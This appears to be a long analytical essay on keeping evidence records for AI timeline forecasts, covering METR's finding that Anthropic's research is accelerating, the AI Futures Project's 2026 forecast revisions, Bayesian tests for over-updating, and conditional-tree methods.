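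*Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis of the jump at Mythos Preview, estimated that the model's training computation was close to the industry's long-term trend but couldn't rule out that it was high for Anthropic. If it was, the jump might be temporary. METR, which could see the actual figures, was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. A forecaster should mark the computation explanation as rejected, with the date and the reason, and leave it in the record so that nobody has to investigate it again.

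Another possibility is that Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, which would make its present pace look more impressive than it is. Suppose its index score rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period, when 13 would have been normal, and now rises by 19 (these numbers are invented). The present pace would be 1.9 times the earlier one but only 1.46 times the normal one. The ratio also depends on the date chosen as the end of the old trend. With earlier data from Anthropic's index, one date gave a speedup of 1.86x and another gave 4.28x, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. The entry should therefore give the baseline period as well as the ratio.

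Forecasters could rely less on Anthropic's history by comparing it with the combined trend for all developers' models, but a combined trend can speed up even when none of its parts does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found this pattern in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic starts with 10% of the total, combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Similarly, the best index score from any developer would rise faster if a fast-improving company took the lead from a slower one.

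The index may also overstate what AI can do. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might apply only to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, not to "messy" ones. METR could repeat its November test, in which models failed to design useful AI evaluations. A clear improvement would suggest that messy work is speeding up too.

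Anthropic might also tune its models to its own internal benchmarks, a possibility that *Over eight months of progress in two* raises. Epoch AI can check this by scoring the new models itself once Anthropic releases them. If they do much worse on Epoch AI's index than on Anthropic's, the 1.9x figure is probably too high.

Recording only the cautious readings would be a mistake. METR also gave reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration: some growth rates had recently risen again, further automation could speed up research more, and the index had sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects (German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). Outsiders can look for such effects in public counts of discoveries, such as those in computer security, mathematics and algorithms that METR researchers Tom Cunningham and Nate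 Rush examined in August. A rise in these counts would also be ambiguous, since it could come from more people using AI instead of from better AI.

| Reading of the 1.9x | What follows if it is right | Observation that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up research | The pace lasts or rises | The pace keeps rising as Claude leads more of the work |
| Other causes sped up research in late 2025 | Part of the acceleration may fade | The pace falls although Claude leads more of the work |
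| Training computation grew faster | The jump is temporary | METR checked internal figures and rejected this |
| Earlier progress was unusually slow | The true speedup is smaller | Anthropic's earlier pace was well below that of similar companies |
| The index favours tasks that are easy to check | Messy work has sped up less | Models still can't design useful evaluations when METR repeats its test |
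| Anthropic tunes models to its own benchmarks | The index overstates ability | The new models score much lower on Epoch AI's index |
| The index misses real-world effects | The true speedup is larger | Public discoveries rise faster than growth in AI use can explain |

Several of these readings could be partly right, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 100%. A forecaster can combine them by estimating how much acceleration each one would remove. In the invented example, correcting for a slow baseline reduces the speedup from 1.9x to 1.46x. If AI accounts for 80% of the remaining acceleration and the other causes fade, the lasting speedup is about 1.37x, so these two fairly modest corrections remove more than half of the original acceleration. Kokotajlo's calculation would then give December 2027, about five months later than it does with a speedup of 2x.

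### The 12-fold staff polls

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Staff had answered them with little effort, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. By Greenblatt's rule for research with a fixed supply of computation, a true 12x labour uplift would make research only 3.9 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5x.

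People are also poor judges of their own speed. Before METR's 2025 trial, developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, though they had taken 19% longer with it. Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, said in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* that the researchers couldn't yet explain the gap. Counting output can also mislead. Anthropic calls its eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

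A forecaster can record the change between the polls as weak support for Kokotajlo's doubling time, with a note on why the evidence is poor. If the average was about 6x with Mythos 5, the excess over 1x grew from 5 to 11, slightly more than one doubling in a few months. But this inference holds only if staff exaggerated by the same factor both times, and nothing in the August record supports that assumption. METR said that surveys and interviews were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but they would also be consistent with many other speeds, so that adds little.

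### Evidence that Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including, according to thezvi, the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR could still publish its conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

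Redactions don't always matter this much. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it withheld some details about its methods and longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato, who works at METR, said none of this had affected the conclusions, so readers could still follow the main argument.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The safety argument is reasonable, but a company concerned only about competitors would have removed much of the same material, so readers can infer little from his explanation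 about what the missing evidence contains.

There are good reasons to trust METR's judgement anyway. It is a nonprofit that takes no payment for evaluating companies' models, and it has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's finding also weakens Anthropic's August statement that its research was not yet twice as fast.

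The result also seems to have gone against what METR's staff expected. They had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because progress usually gets harder and depends on growing supplies of computation. This makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for.

On the other hand, METR could assess only what Anthropic showed it. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. Two Anthropic researchers collected data and did some of the analysis. They probably knew the subject better than anyone else METR could have worked with, but METR may have adopted some of their assumptions. AI companies also give METR access to their models and free use of them. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that some experts worry about evaluators' independence because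 Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

Any bias could run in either direction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like fast progress, but evidence of acceleration could also strengthen the case for regulation. METR's staff disagreed among themselves about the evidence, and their view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. thezvi reads METR as implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it all as further support.

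The safest entry records what METR concluded and notes that others can't check the evidence it saw. This counts as one finding, however many redacted measurements it rests on. The entry should also state what kinds of evidence are missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* similarly lists the types of non-public material it considered, such as the results of internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

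A forecaster can then work out the date with and without the withheld evidence. In Kokotajlo's calculation, Anthropic's published 1.7x would put the Automated Coder about 12 and a half months after August 2026, while METR's 1.9x would put it 11 months after. The difference is small, so the redactions have little effect on the estimated size of the acceleration. They matter much more for judging its cause and whether it will last. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident of this, and readers can't examine its reasons. A forecaster who gives that judgement no weight should assign a much higher probability to a fall in the pace.

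Anthropic could settle some of these doubts without publishing the data. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 involved an "assurance checklist", according to Sato. METR could also give Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that it won't run short of training data within a year, and Anthropic could answer without revealing how it trains its models. Under a separate agreement announced in October, six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly challenge them without revealing the redacted material. If it did, a forecaster would have a reason to lower the quality rating of any entry that depended on that material.

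## How should the record be kept when forecasts change every few months?

Forecasters who often revise their dates should keep every old forecast and record which assumption changed in each revision and why. Without those notes, nobody can tell later whether a date moved because of new evidence, a new definition or a new model. The AI Futures Project is a good case because it has published its forecasts and most of its reasons since April 2025. Its dates have since moved later and then earlier again.

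### AI 2027 and its first revisions

When the AI 2027 project began in the summer of 2024, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, was 2027. By publication it was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team left the story in 2027, partly because Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely single year and partly because changing it would have been annoying. Other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Lifland gave a similar account in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). An evidence record begun at publication would have needed separate entries for the date in the story and for each author's median.

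The scenario came with a model of when a company would develop a superhuman coder. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the model's methods extended METR's trend in time horizons.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal went through that method part by part and criticized, among other things, the case for superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. This assumption has a large effect on the forecast. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 50 months in total. A forecast that started with a time horizon a thousand times shorter, but with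 the same five-month first doubling, would reach infinity on the same day. Better measurements of today's time horizon therefore can't make up for a weak argument about the shape of the curve.

The AI Futures Project accepted some of the criticisms. It dropped an argument for superexponential growth that was based on the difference between companies' public and internal models. It agreed that a graph it had posted did not closely represent the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. It also paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. But it defended the modelling in general and was already restructuring the model.

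None of these changes came from new evidence about AI. A forecaster should log them as corrections, because otherwise a later reader might think AI progress had slowed.

The restructured model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the delay came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less than the old model assumed before it could fully automate coding. For example, if the remaining research would take six years without AI's help, an average speedup of 2x would reduce that to three years, but 1.2x would reduce it only to five.

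The group also replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, which a company would only have to value more than its human engineers. An Automated Coder doesn't have to be much faster and cheaper than the best engineer, so the new milestone is probably a little easier to reach. The new definition therefore can't explain why the date moved later.

The delay of three to five years was also a change in the model's prediction, not in the forecasters' own beliefs. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Both had always allowed for things the model left out. In January the group added clarifications about how its forecasts had changed since AI 2027. A record can avoid confusing the two by listing the model's result and the forecaster's own date in separate columns.

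### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a pace of progress, where 1x means that progress matched the scenario. They put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

The result depended on how they averaged the predictions. They grouped related predictions into categories, and averages over the categories came to between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought this was a worse indicator. In July they noted on the original post that, with more data, the pace looked more like 75%. By August they put it at 70% to 90%. A reader who didn't know which average they had used could wrongly attribute part of that rise to a change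 of method.

The accuracy of the predictions varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than the leading company's did in the scenario.

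Old versions of a forecast belong in the record even when they are wrong, because the grade can depend on which version is used. When the group graded its prediction for time horizons, progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph it had originally shared, which contained an error. If the group had deleted the faulty graph and graded only the corrected path, its readers would not have known that the prediction they remembered had done much worse.

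The weakest result was on the group's measure of how much AI was speeding up software research. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts said the group's own scoring put this speedup at only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. The critic objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that these are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. One of the forecasters replied that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast.

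Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute the shortfall mainly to their lower estimate for early 2025, so uplift might still have been growing quickly from a lower start. A forecaster who had overwritten the old starting value would have lost that explanation.

At this point the December assumption of small early speedups looked sensible. At 65% of the predicted pace, the story's year-long progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With an allowance for slower growth in computation and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

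### The updates of April and August 2026

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons:

1. METR had released a new version of its time horizon measurements.
2. METR had measured three new models: Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
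3. Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 months, and Lifland every 4.5, where both had previously said 5.5.
4. Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

The first three of these four reasons belong under one finding, because the shorter doubling time came largely from the new measurements and the new models. The fourth is a judgement, which Kokotajlo based on how impressive he found Opus 4.6. Unlike the others, it concerns how far AI has to go, not how fast it is moving.

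When two assumptions change together, the share of the shift credited to each can depend on which is changed first. Suppose ten doublings remained under the old assumptions. At 5.5 months each, they would take 55 months. Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, and the remaining 8.4 take about 34 months at the new pace, so the forecast is 21 months shorter. If the forecaster changes the requirement first, it accounts for nearly nine of those months. If the doubling time changes first, the requirement accounts for only about six. The record should show the effect of each change alone and the combined effect, so that readers don't mistake the split from one order for the true one.

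Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner than they did. They argued that the absence of such researchers would be a good reason to doubt an early date, so their existence must count slightly in its favour. This reasoning is correct, but the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1, because a few enthusiasts would be easy to find at AI companies whether or not the milestone was near.

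The August update changed the method more than the dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. Lifland and colleagues had become uncomfortable relying on time horizons, because it was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. So they added estimates based on coding uplift, which they favoured, and on revenue. They also changed the model to account for the training a company must do before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast progress after the milestone less likely.

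In August the group also settled on forecasting the fastest feasible progress. Probabilities from before and after that update may therefore refer to different events, even if both are labelled "Automated Coder by 2030". The correct adjustment differs for each author because they had not all been assuming the same thing.

### What changed in November

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, the AI Futures Project published another update. Lifland and colleagues said they wanted to publish it quickly and that it might contain some modelling errors. They took METR's report to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, so the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the earlier pace, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7.

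Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. For most of its first year and a half, AI 2027 had predicted faster progress than actually occurred, but a 1.7x speedup was about five months ahead of its scenario.

This update focused on a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. The AI Futures Project defines it roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors now thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The medians below show why each milestone needs its own row.

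| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In August, Kokotajlo gave November 2027 as his date for automating coding, and in November he gave 2027 as his date for automating research. Someone who remembered only the dates might think he had hardly changed his mind, but his forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher had moved by a year or more. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes a post with Lifland's forecast for the same milestone, which had moved by about three years.

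The forecast also gives a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could do all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. This third milestone requires a further assumption about how easily research skill carries over to other work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only AI research. People who expect a long wait usually think the difficulty is collecting data from other fields, and METR's report gives them no reason to think otherwise. The evidence for faster research should therefore go in the row for the Superhuman AI Researcher, since it affects the later milestone only through that further assumption.

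### Six methods and much less data

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Some depend on research taste, roughly the ability to choose worthwhile ideas and experiments. One depends on a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps speeding up its own improvement without needing more chips.

| Method | Date | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
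| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of AI progress |
| Extend the rise in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff surveys |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 | Anthropic's data on automation |
| Extend the rise in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | Capabilities index and, for the later date, staff surveys |
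| Tom Davidson's simple model | During 2027 | A software-only singularity |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's report and the full model |

Several of the methods behind the six dates use the same evidence, so the dates don't count as six independent confirmations. The first method is a simplified version of the full model used in the last. The second uses staff surveys directly and the fourth uses them partly, and METR also saw internal surveys when it assessed Anthropic. The data on automation also come from the same company over the same months.

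Forecasters can count the same evidence twice by running it through two models, just as they can by reading the same news twice. Suppose two models both use METR's report, and under each, the report's data are three times as likely if the milestone will arrive in 2027 as if it won't. A forecaster who starts at 50% should end at 75%. Multiplying the two ratios would wrongly give 9 to 1, or 90%. The record should have one entry for the report, with both models listed beneath it. If the models disagree, the difference shows how much the forecast depends on modelling choices, and the forecaster can average their results or report the range.

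The last method needs particular care. The AI Futures Project ran its model many times with different settings, kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November, and looked at when those runs reached the milestone. This is a reasonable use of Bayes' rule if the model is sound, but a result that was very unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt it.

Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a forecaster thought beforehand that the model was 80% likely to be sound. If it is sound, there is a 4% chance that the true speedup is 1.7x and a 10% chance that METR's figures suggest 1.7x by mistake. If it isn't, there is a 50% chance of a result like METR's. After the report, there is a 47% chance that the model is wrong and a 38% chance that the model is sound but METR's estimate is too high. The surviving runs describe only the remaining 15%, in which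 the model is sound and an outcome it gave a low probability has happened.

The AI Futures Project used the surviving runs partly to see which settings were plausible, and didn't rely on them alone. When it also required the runs to show a 1.2x speedup in May, the predicted date moved later, because that meant the speedup had grown more slowly than in most of the runs that matched only November.

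In the median surviving run, AI also already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, a claim that can be checked. The models' failure to design useful evaluations in METR's November test is some evidence against it. Designing evaluations is only one kind of research, but the finding is worth recording beside the February 2027 date.

### Why the model was wrong

Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations in both the model's parameter values and its structure. One of their leading candidates concerned coding by AI that is close to becoming an Automated Coder. They called the analysis highly preliminary and could not reach strong conclusions, a common difficulty when a prediction that rests on several assumptions fails.

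How the forecast should change depends on which explanation is right. AI might have been more skilled than the August settings implied, in which case the Automated Coder was closer. Or its skill might have been about right but sped up research more than the model allowed. Research would then be going faster, with the remaining distance to the Automated Coder unchanged. Better measurements of coding uplift could help distinguish the two, because uplift should be higher than the model predicted if the first explanation is right.

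Tadepalli offers a different explanation, which is that growth in the computation used for experiments sped up. METR had ruled out faster growth only in the computation used for training. He thinks Anthropic would have been foolish not to give its researchers more computation as AI made them more productive. In Greenblatt's model of research speed, doubling the computation for experiments relative to its trend would make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli therefore expects experiments were roughly as important as AI labour.

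His example doesn't support a conclusion that strong. METR's 80% already allows for other causes speeding up progress by 1.2x. If experimental computation sped up progress by 1.24x and was the only other cause, AI would still be responsible for about 1.6x. For the two to contribute equally, each would have to speed up progress by about 1.4x. If Greenblatt's relationship holds for larger increases, that would take about three times the expected computation. Anthropic could have bought that much, but nobody has shown that it did.

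Two people who agree on every fact could still report different percentages of progress due to AI, because they may define "due to AI" differently. If Anthropic increased its computation because AI had made its researchers more productive, one might count the extra progress as due to AI and the other might not.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up researchers as much as they say. In an earlier explanation of METR's report, he showed that making researchers seven times as fast could make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. He later calculated that, if this were true, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best AI. He suspected its staff would disagree.

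OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, and *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computation, or 40% of its staff, to keep the leading coding agents for three months. Tadepalli converts this into a 1.3x speedup for researchers and about 1.1x for overall progress. He notes that the question compared these agents with GPT-5.2, an older model, so the answers measure the advantage of newer AI over older AI. The speedup compared with no AI would be larger. The answers also come from a different company.

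The measurements available in early 2026 supported the December assumption about early speedups, and the group's grading put uplift far behind AI 2027. By November, METR's report was strong evidence against the assumption, since AI seemed to be speeding up research by 1.7x while people still did much of the work. The assumption could still be roughly right if METR's estimate is too high. With the same 80% share for AI, the low end of METR's range would imply a speedup of about 1.2x, and the high end about 2.1x. A forecaster should mark the assumption as doubtful, keep the evidence that once supported it, and note that the evidence from 2025 was about much weaker AI.

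Evidence published later in November was also mixed. OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 35% of research tasks that would take people four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* objects that the length of task the agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than in AI 2027. Both can be true, because AI can improve quickly from a low success rate without becoming reliable.

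### Learning and noise

People disagreed about whether forecasters were reacting too much or too little. Tadepalli thought people were updating too quickly and found their updates suspiciously asymmetric. thezvi thought some people were overreacting but many of the changes were overdue, since AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

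In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Atanasov and colleagues (2020) studied more than 400,000 tournament forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. Less accurate ones tended to either repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes.

Small revisions don't always improve a forecast. People who revised in small steps did better because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. Those who revised often also looked at more information. When strong evidence arrives, it is a mistake to revise only slightly in order to resemble the best forecasters. Still, a large revision is a reason to check whether weaker evidence should have changed the forecast sooner.

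Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a test for excessive revision. A forecaster who uses evidence properly should, on average, become more certain in proportion to how much their probabilities move. Movement is the sum of the squared changes. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the event. It is highest at 50% and falls to zero when the answer is certain. For someone who follows Bayes' rule:

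expected movement = expected reduction in p(1 − p)

This follows because a good forecaster can't predict the direction of their own next revision. If they expected to raise a probability next month, they should raise it now. So if today's probability is p and the next one is q, the average value of q must be p. The expected squared change is then the average of q², minus p². The expected reduction in uncertainty is (p − p²) minus the average of (q − q²), which is the same amount because p and the average of q cancel out.

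Suppose someone's probability that an Automated Coder will arrive by the end of 2028 goes from 0.5 to 0.3, then to 0.6 and 0.8.

| Revision | Squared change | Uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.5 | – | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The movement is 0.17, but uncertainty has fallen by only 0.09. The forecaster has moved almost twice as much as the reduction would justify on average, and might be reacting to noise.

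It might also mean nothing, because a perfect forecaster could follow the same path. Suppose that from 0.5 the forecast is equally likely to move to 0.3 or 0.7 when the next piece of evidence arrives. From 0.3 it has a 40% chance of moving to 0.6 and a 60% chance of moving to 0.1, and from 0.6 it is equally likely to move to 0.8 or 0.4. At every step the average of the possible next values equals the current one, so the forecaster does nothing wrong, yet they will follow the path in the table 10% of the time. If they had instead gone from 0.3 to 0.1 and stopped, the movement would have been 0.08 and the reduction 0.16, because the two balance only on average over many paths.

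The test can also detect slow reactions. A forecaster who goes from 0.5 to 0.9 in four equal steps has a movement of only 0.04, while their uncertainty has fallen by 0.16. One such path proves little, but if the pattern recurs across different questions, the forecaster is probably giving new evidence too little weight. Passing the test doesn't prove skill. Someone who says 50% and ignores all news until the answer is known still passes, because their movement and their reduction in uncertainty are both 0.25.

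Testing whether the AI Futures Project's forecasters react to noise requires the probability they gave a fixed event at each revision. Their published medians are dates, so they can't be used for this test. A forecaster can easily record both. In August, for instance, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. If he published a new probability for that deadline at each update and kept the definition the same, his later changes could be tested.

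Even then, one milestone would give only one path. Adding his probabilities for 2028 and 2030 would hardly help, because the same news moves all three. Short questions about different subjects, such as next quarter's revenue or the next benchmark score, would give a reasonable sample much sooner.

### A log of revisions

A forecaster can keep this history in a log beside the main record. Each revision gets a date, and the old entry stays readable under the new one. For every change, the log should give the old value, the new value, the reason and the effect on the date. It should also classify the change, since a better definition and a faster doubling time can shift the date equally while implying very different things about AI. These are some of the AI Futures Project's changes in 2026:

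| Update | Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| April | New version of METR's time horizons | Measurement |
| April | Kokotajlo's doubling time falls from 5.5 months to 4 | Evidence |
| April | Kokotajlo's required time horizon falls from three years to one | Judgement |
| August | Forecasts assume the fastest feasible progress | Definition |
| August | Software improvements take effect only after training | Model |
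| November | AI is speeding up progress by 1.7x | Evidence, with the cause disputed |

When a milestone's definition changes, the forecaster should use the same evidence to give a forecast under both the old and new definitions. Suppose someone's median moves from 2030 to 2028 on the day they adopt an easier milestone. If their median for the old milestone is now 2029, then one year of the change came from evidence and the other from the definition. Without the second forecast under the old definition, a later reader couldn't separate the two.

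The record should also separate the effect of a revised test from the effect of new models. If METR releases a new version of its test, the forecaster should calculate the doubling time for the same models under both versions before adding any new ones. Any difference between those two results comes from the test, and any change after that comes from the new models.

An entry made in a hurry should be marked as such and given a date for checking it. The November update would be a good candidate because it warns of possible errors and doesn't explain the model's failure. If the check finds a mistake, the correction gets its own line in the log.

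### When to review the forecast

The AI Futures Project planned to update its forecasts every quarter, but other publications and changes to the model delayed the second-quarter update until mid-August. Important news can also arrive between scheduled updates, so forecasters need triggers, events that require a review whenever they happen. They should choose these in advance, because once a surprising result has appeared, it is easy to find a reason why it doesn't count.

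According to the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, training computation has been growing four- to sixfold a year, so growth below threefold or above eightfold in a year could trigger a review. A large training run could also trigger one if its results fall clearly outside the range predicted from past runs.

| Trigger | What to review |
|---|---|
| Training computation grows less than threefold or more than eightfold in a year | Assumptions about investment and chips |
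| A large training run does much better or worse than scaling laws predict | The expected gain from more computation |
| Something happens that the model gave less than a 5% chance | The model's structure as well as its settings |
| A forecaster discovers that colleagues read the milestone differently | The definition, before anyone changes a date |

The thresholds are only suggestions, but each row should lead to a review whether progress is faster or slower than expected. If only fast progress leads to a review, the forecasts will tend to move earlier even when the evidence is balanced.

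The METR report would have set off the third trigger in November. That trigger would have called for the AI Futures Project to question its model, but would not have specified a new date. Moving the date automatically would be risky, because the surprise might have come from a faulty measurement.

It is best to have only a few triggers. If a forecaster watches 20 independent indicators and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given quarter, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm that quarter. With three indicators, the chance is 14%. A forecaster who keeps investigating false alarms will probably start to ignore them, so the triggers should cover only assumptions that would substantially change the forecast if they were wrong. Smaller surprises can wait for the next scheduled review.

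## How does this practice compare with other forecasting methods?

An evidence record shows why a forecaster believes in a date and what would change that belief, but it doesn't produce a probability. Many other methods produce a probability, but usually without the reasons behind it. Surveys and markets, for example, can produce one within days. A useful comparison covers how each method handles assumptions, what it needs, how well it has worked, and where it fails for AI milestones.

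### Conditional trees

The forecasting method most similar to an evidence record is the conditional tree, a diagram of events that would each raise or lower the probability of some later outcome. It is like a list of signposts with a number attached to each event. The Forecasting Research Institute developed the method because most earlier research had focused on making forecasts more accurate and paid little attention to which questions were worth forecasting.

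For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and other extreme risks and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, then proposed events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. They turned the ideas into 75 questions with precise rules for settling the answer. One expert's worry about AI taking over administration became a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year.

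The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their belief about the outcome. It depends on how much each possible answer would change the belief and how likely that answer is. The researchers reported it as a percentage of the maximum, which is the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

The same measure works for signposts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that an Automated Coder will arrive by the end of 2028. They think a signpost has a 60% chance of appearing. Their forecast would rise to 70% if it appeared and fall to 20% if it didn't. Their uncertainty, again measured as p(1 − p), starts at 0.25 and would fall to an average of 0.19, a 24% reduction. An event that would settle the question but has only a 1% chance of happening would reduce uncertainty by about 1% on average.

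Eight superforecasters rated a selection of the new questions from the interviews, and seven of them also rated popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve in 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was 11, but the difference was not statistically significant.

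The comparison set was fairly easy to beat. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, popular questions tend to be ones people find important in themselves, and the platforms weren't looking for questions that would change anyone's mind about extinction. The result shows that searching deliberately for such questions works better than taking popular ones, but not that interviews would produce better signposts than a careful forecaster could write alone.

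The measure also depends on people knowing how they would react to news that hasn't arrived. At first, many of the forecasters gave logically impossible answers, which implied that an event and extinction were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all. Nobody can check the predicted changes of mind until the questions begin to resolve in 2030. Even the best question would have removed only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. A tree for an AI milestone might do better, since its events and outcome could be only a year or two apart.

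The method takes a lot of work. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions, and only 11 of them gave forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shortening the interviews and taking one or two questions from each. A single team can keep an evidence record with far less work, though it will probably miss some ideas that 24 outsiders would suggest.

### Adversarial collaboration

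The experts and the superforecasters often wanted to know different things. Learning that nobody had built an aligned AGI by 2070 would have removed about 15% of the experts' uncertainty but less than 1% of the superforecasters'. An aligned AGI here means one that has the goals its developers intended, according to tests and expert judgment. The samples were tiny, but the pattern suggests that two people could each keep a good record and still find each other's signposts almost irrelevant.

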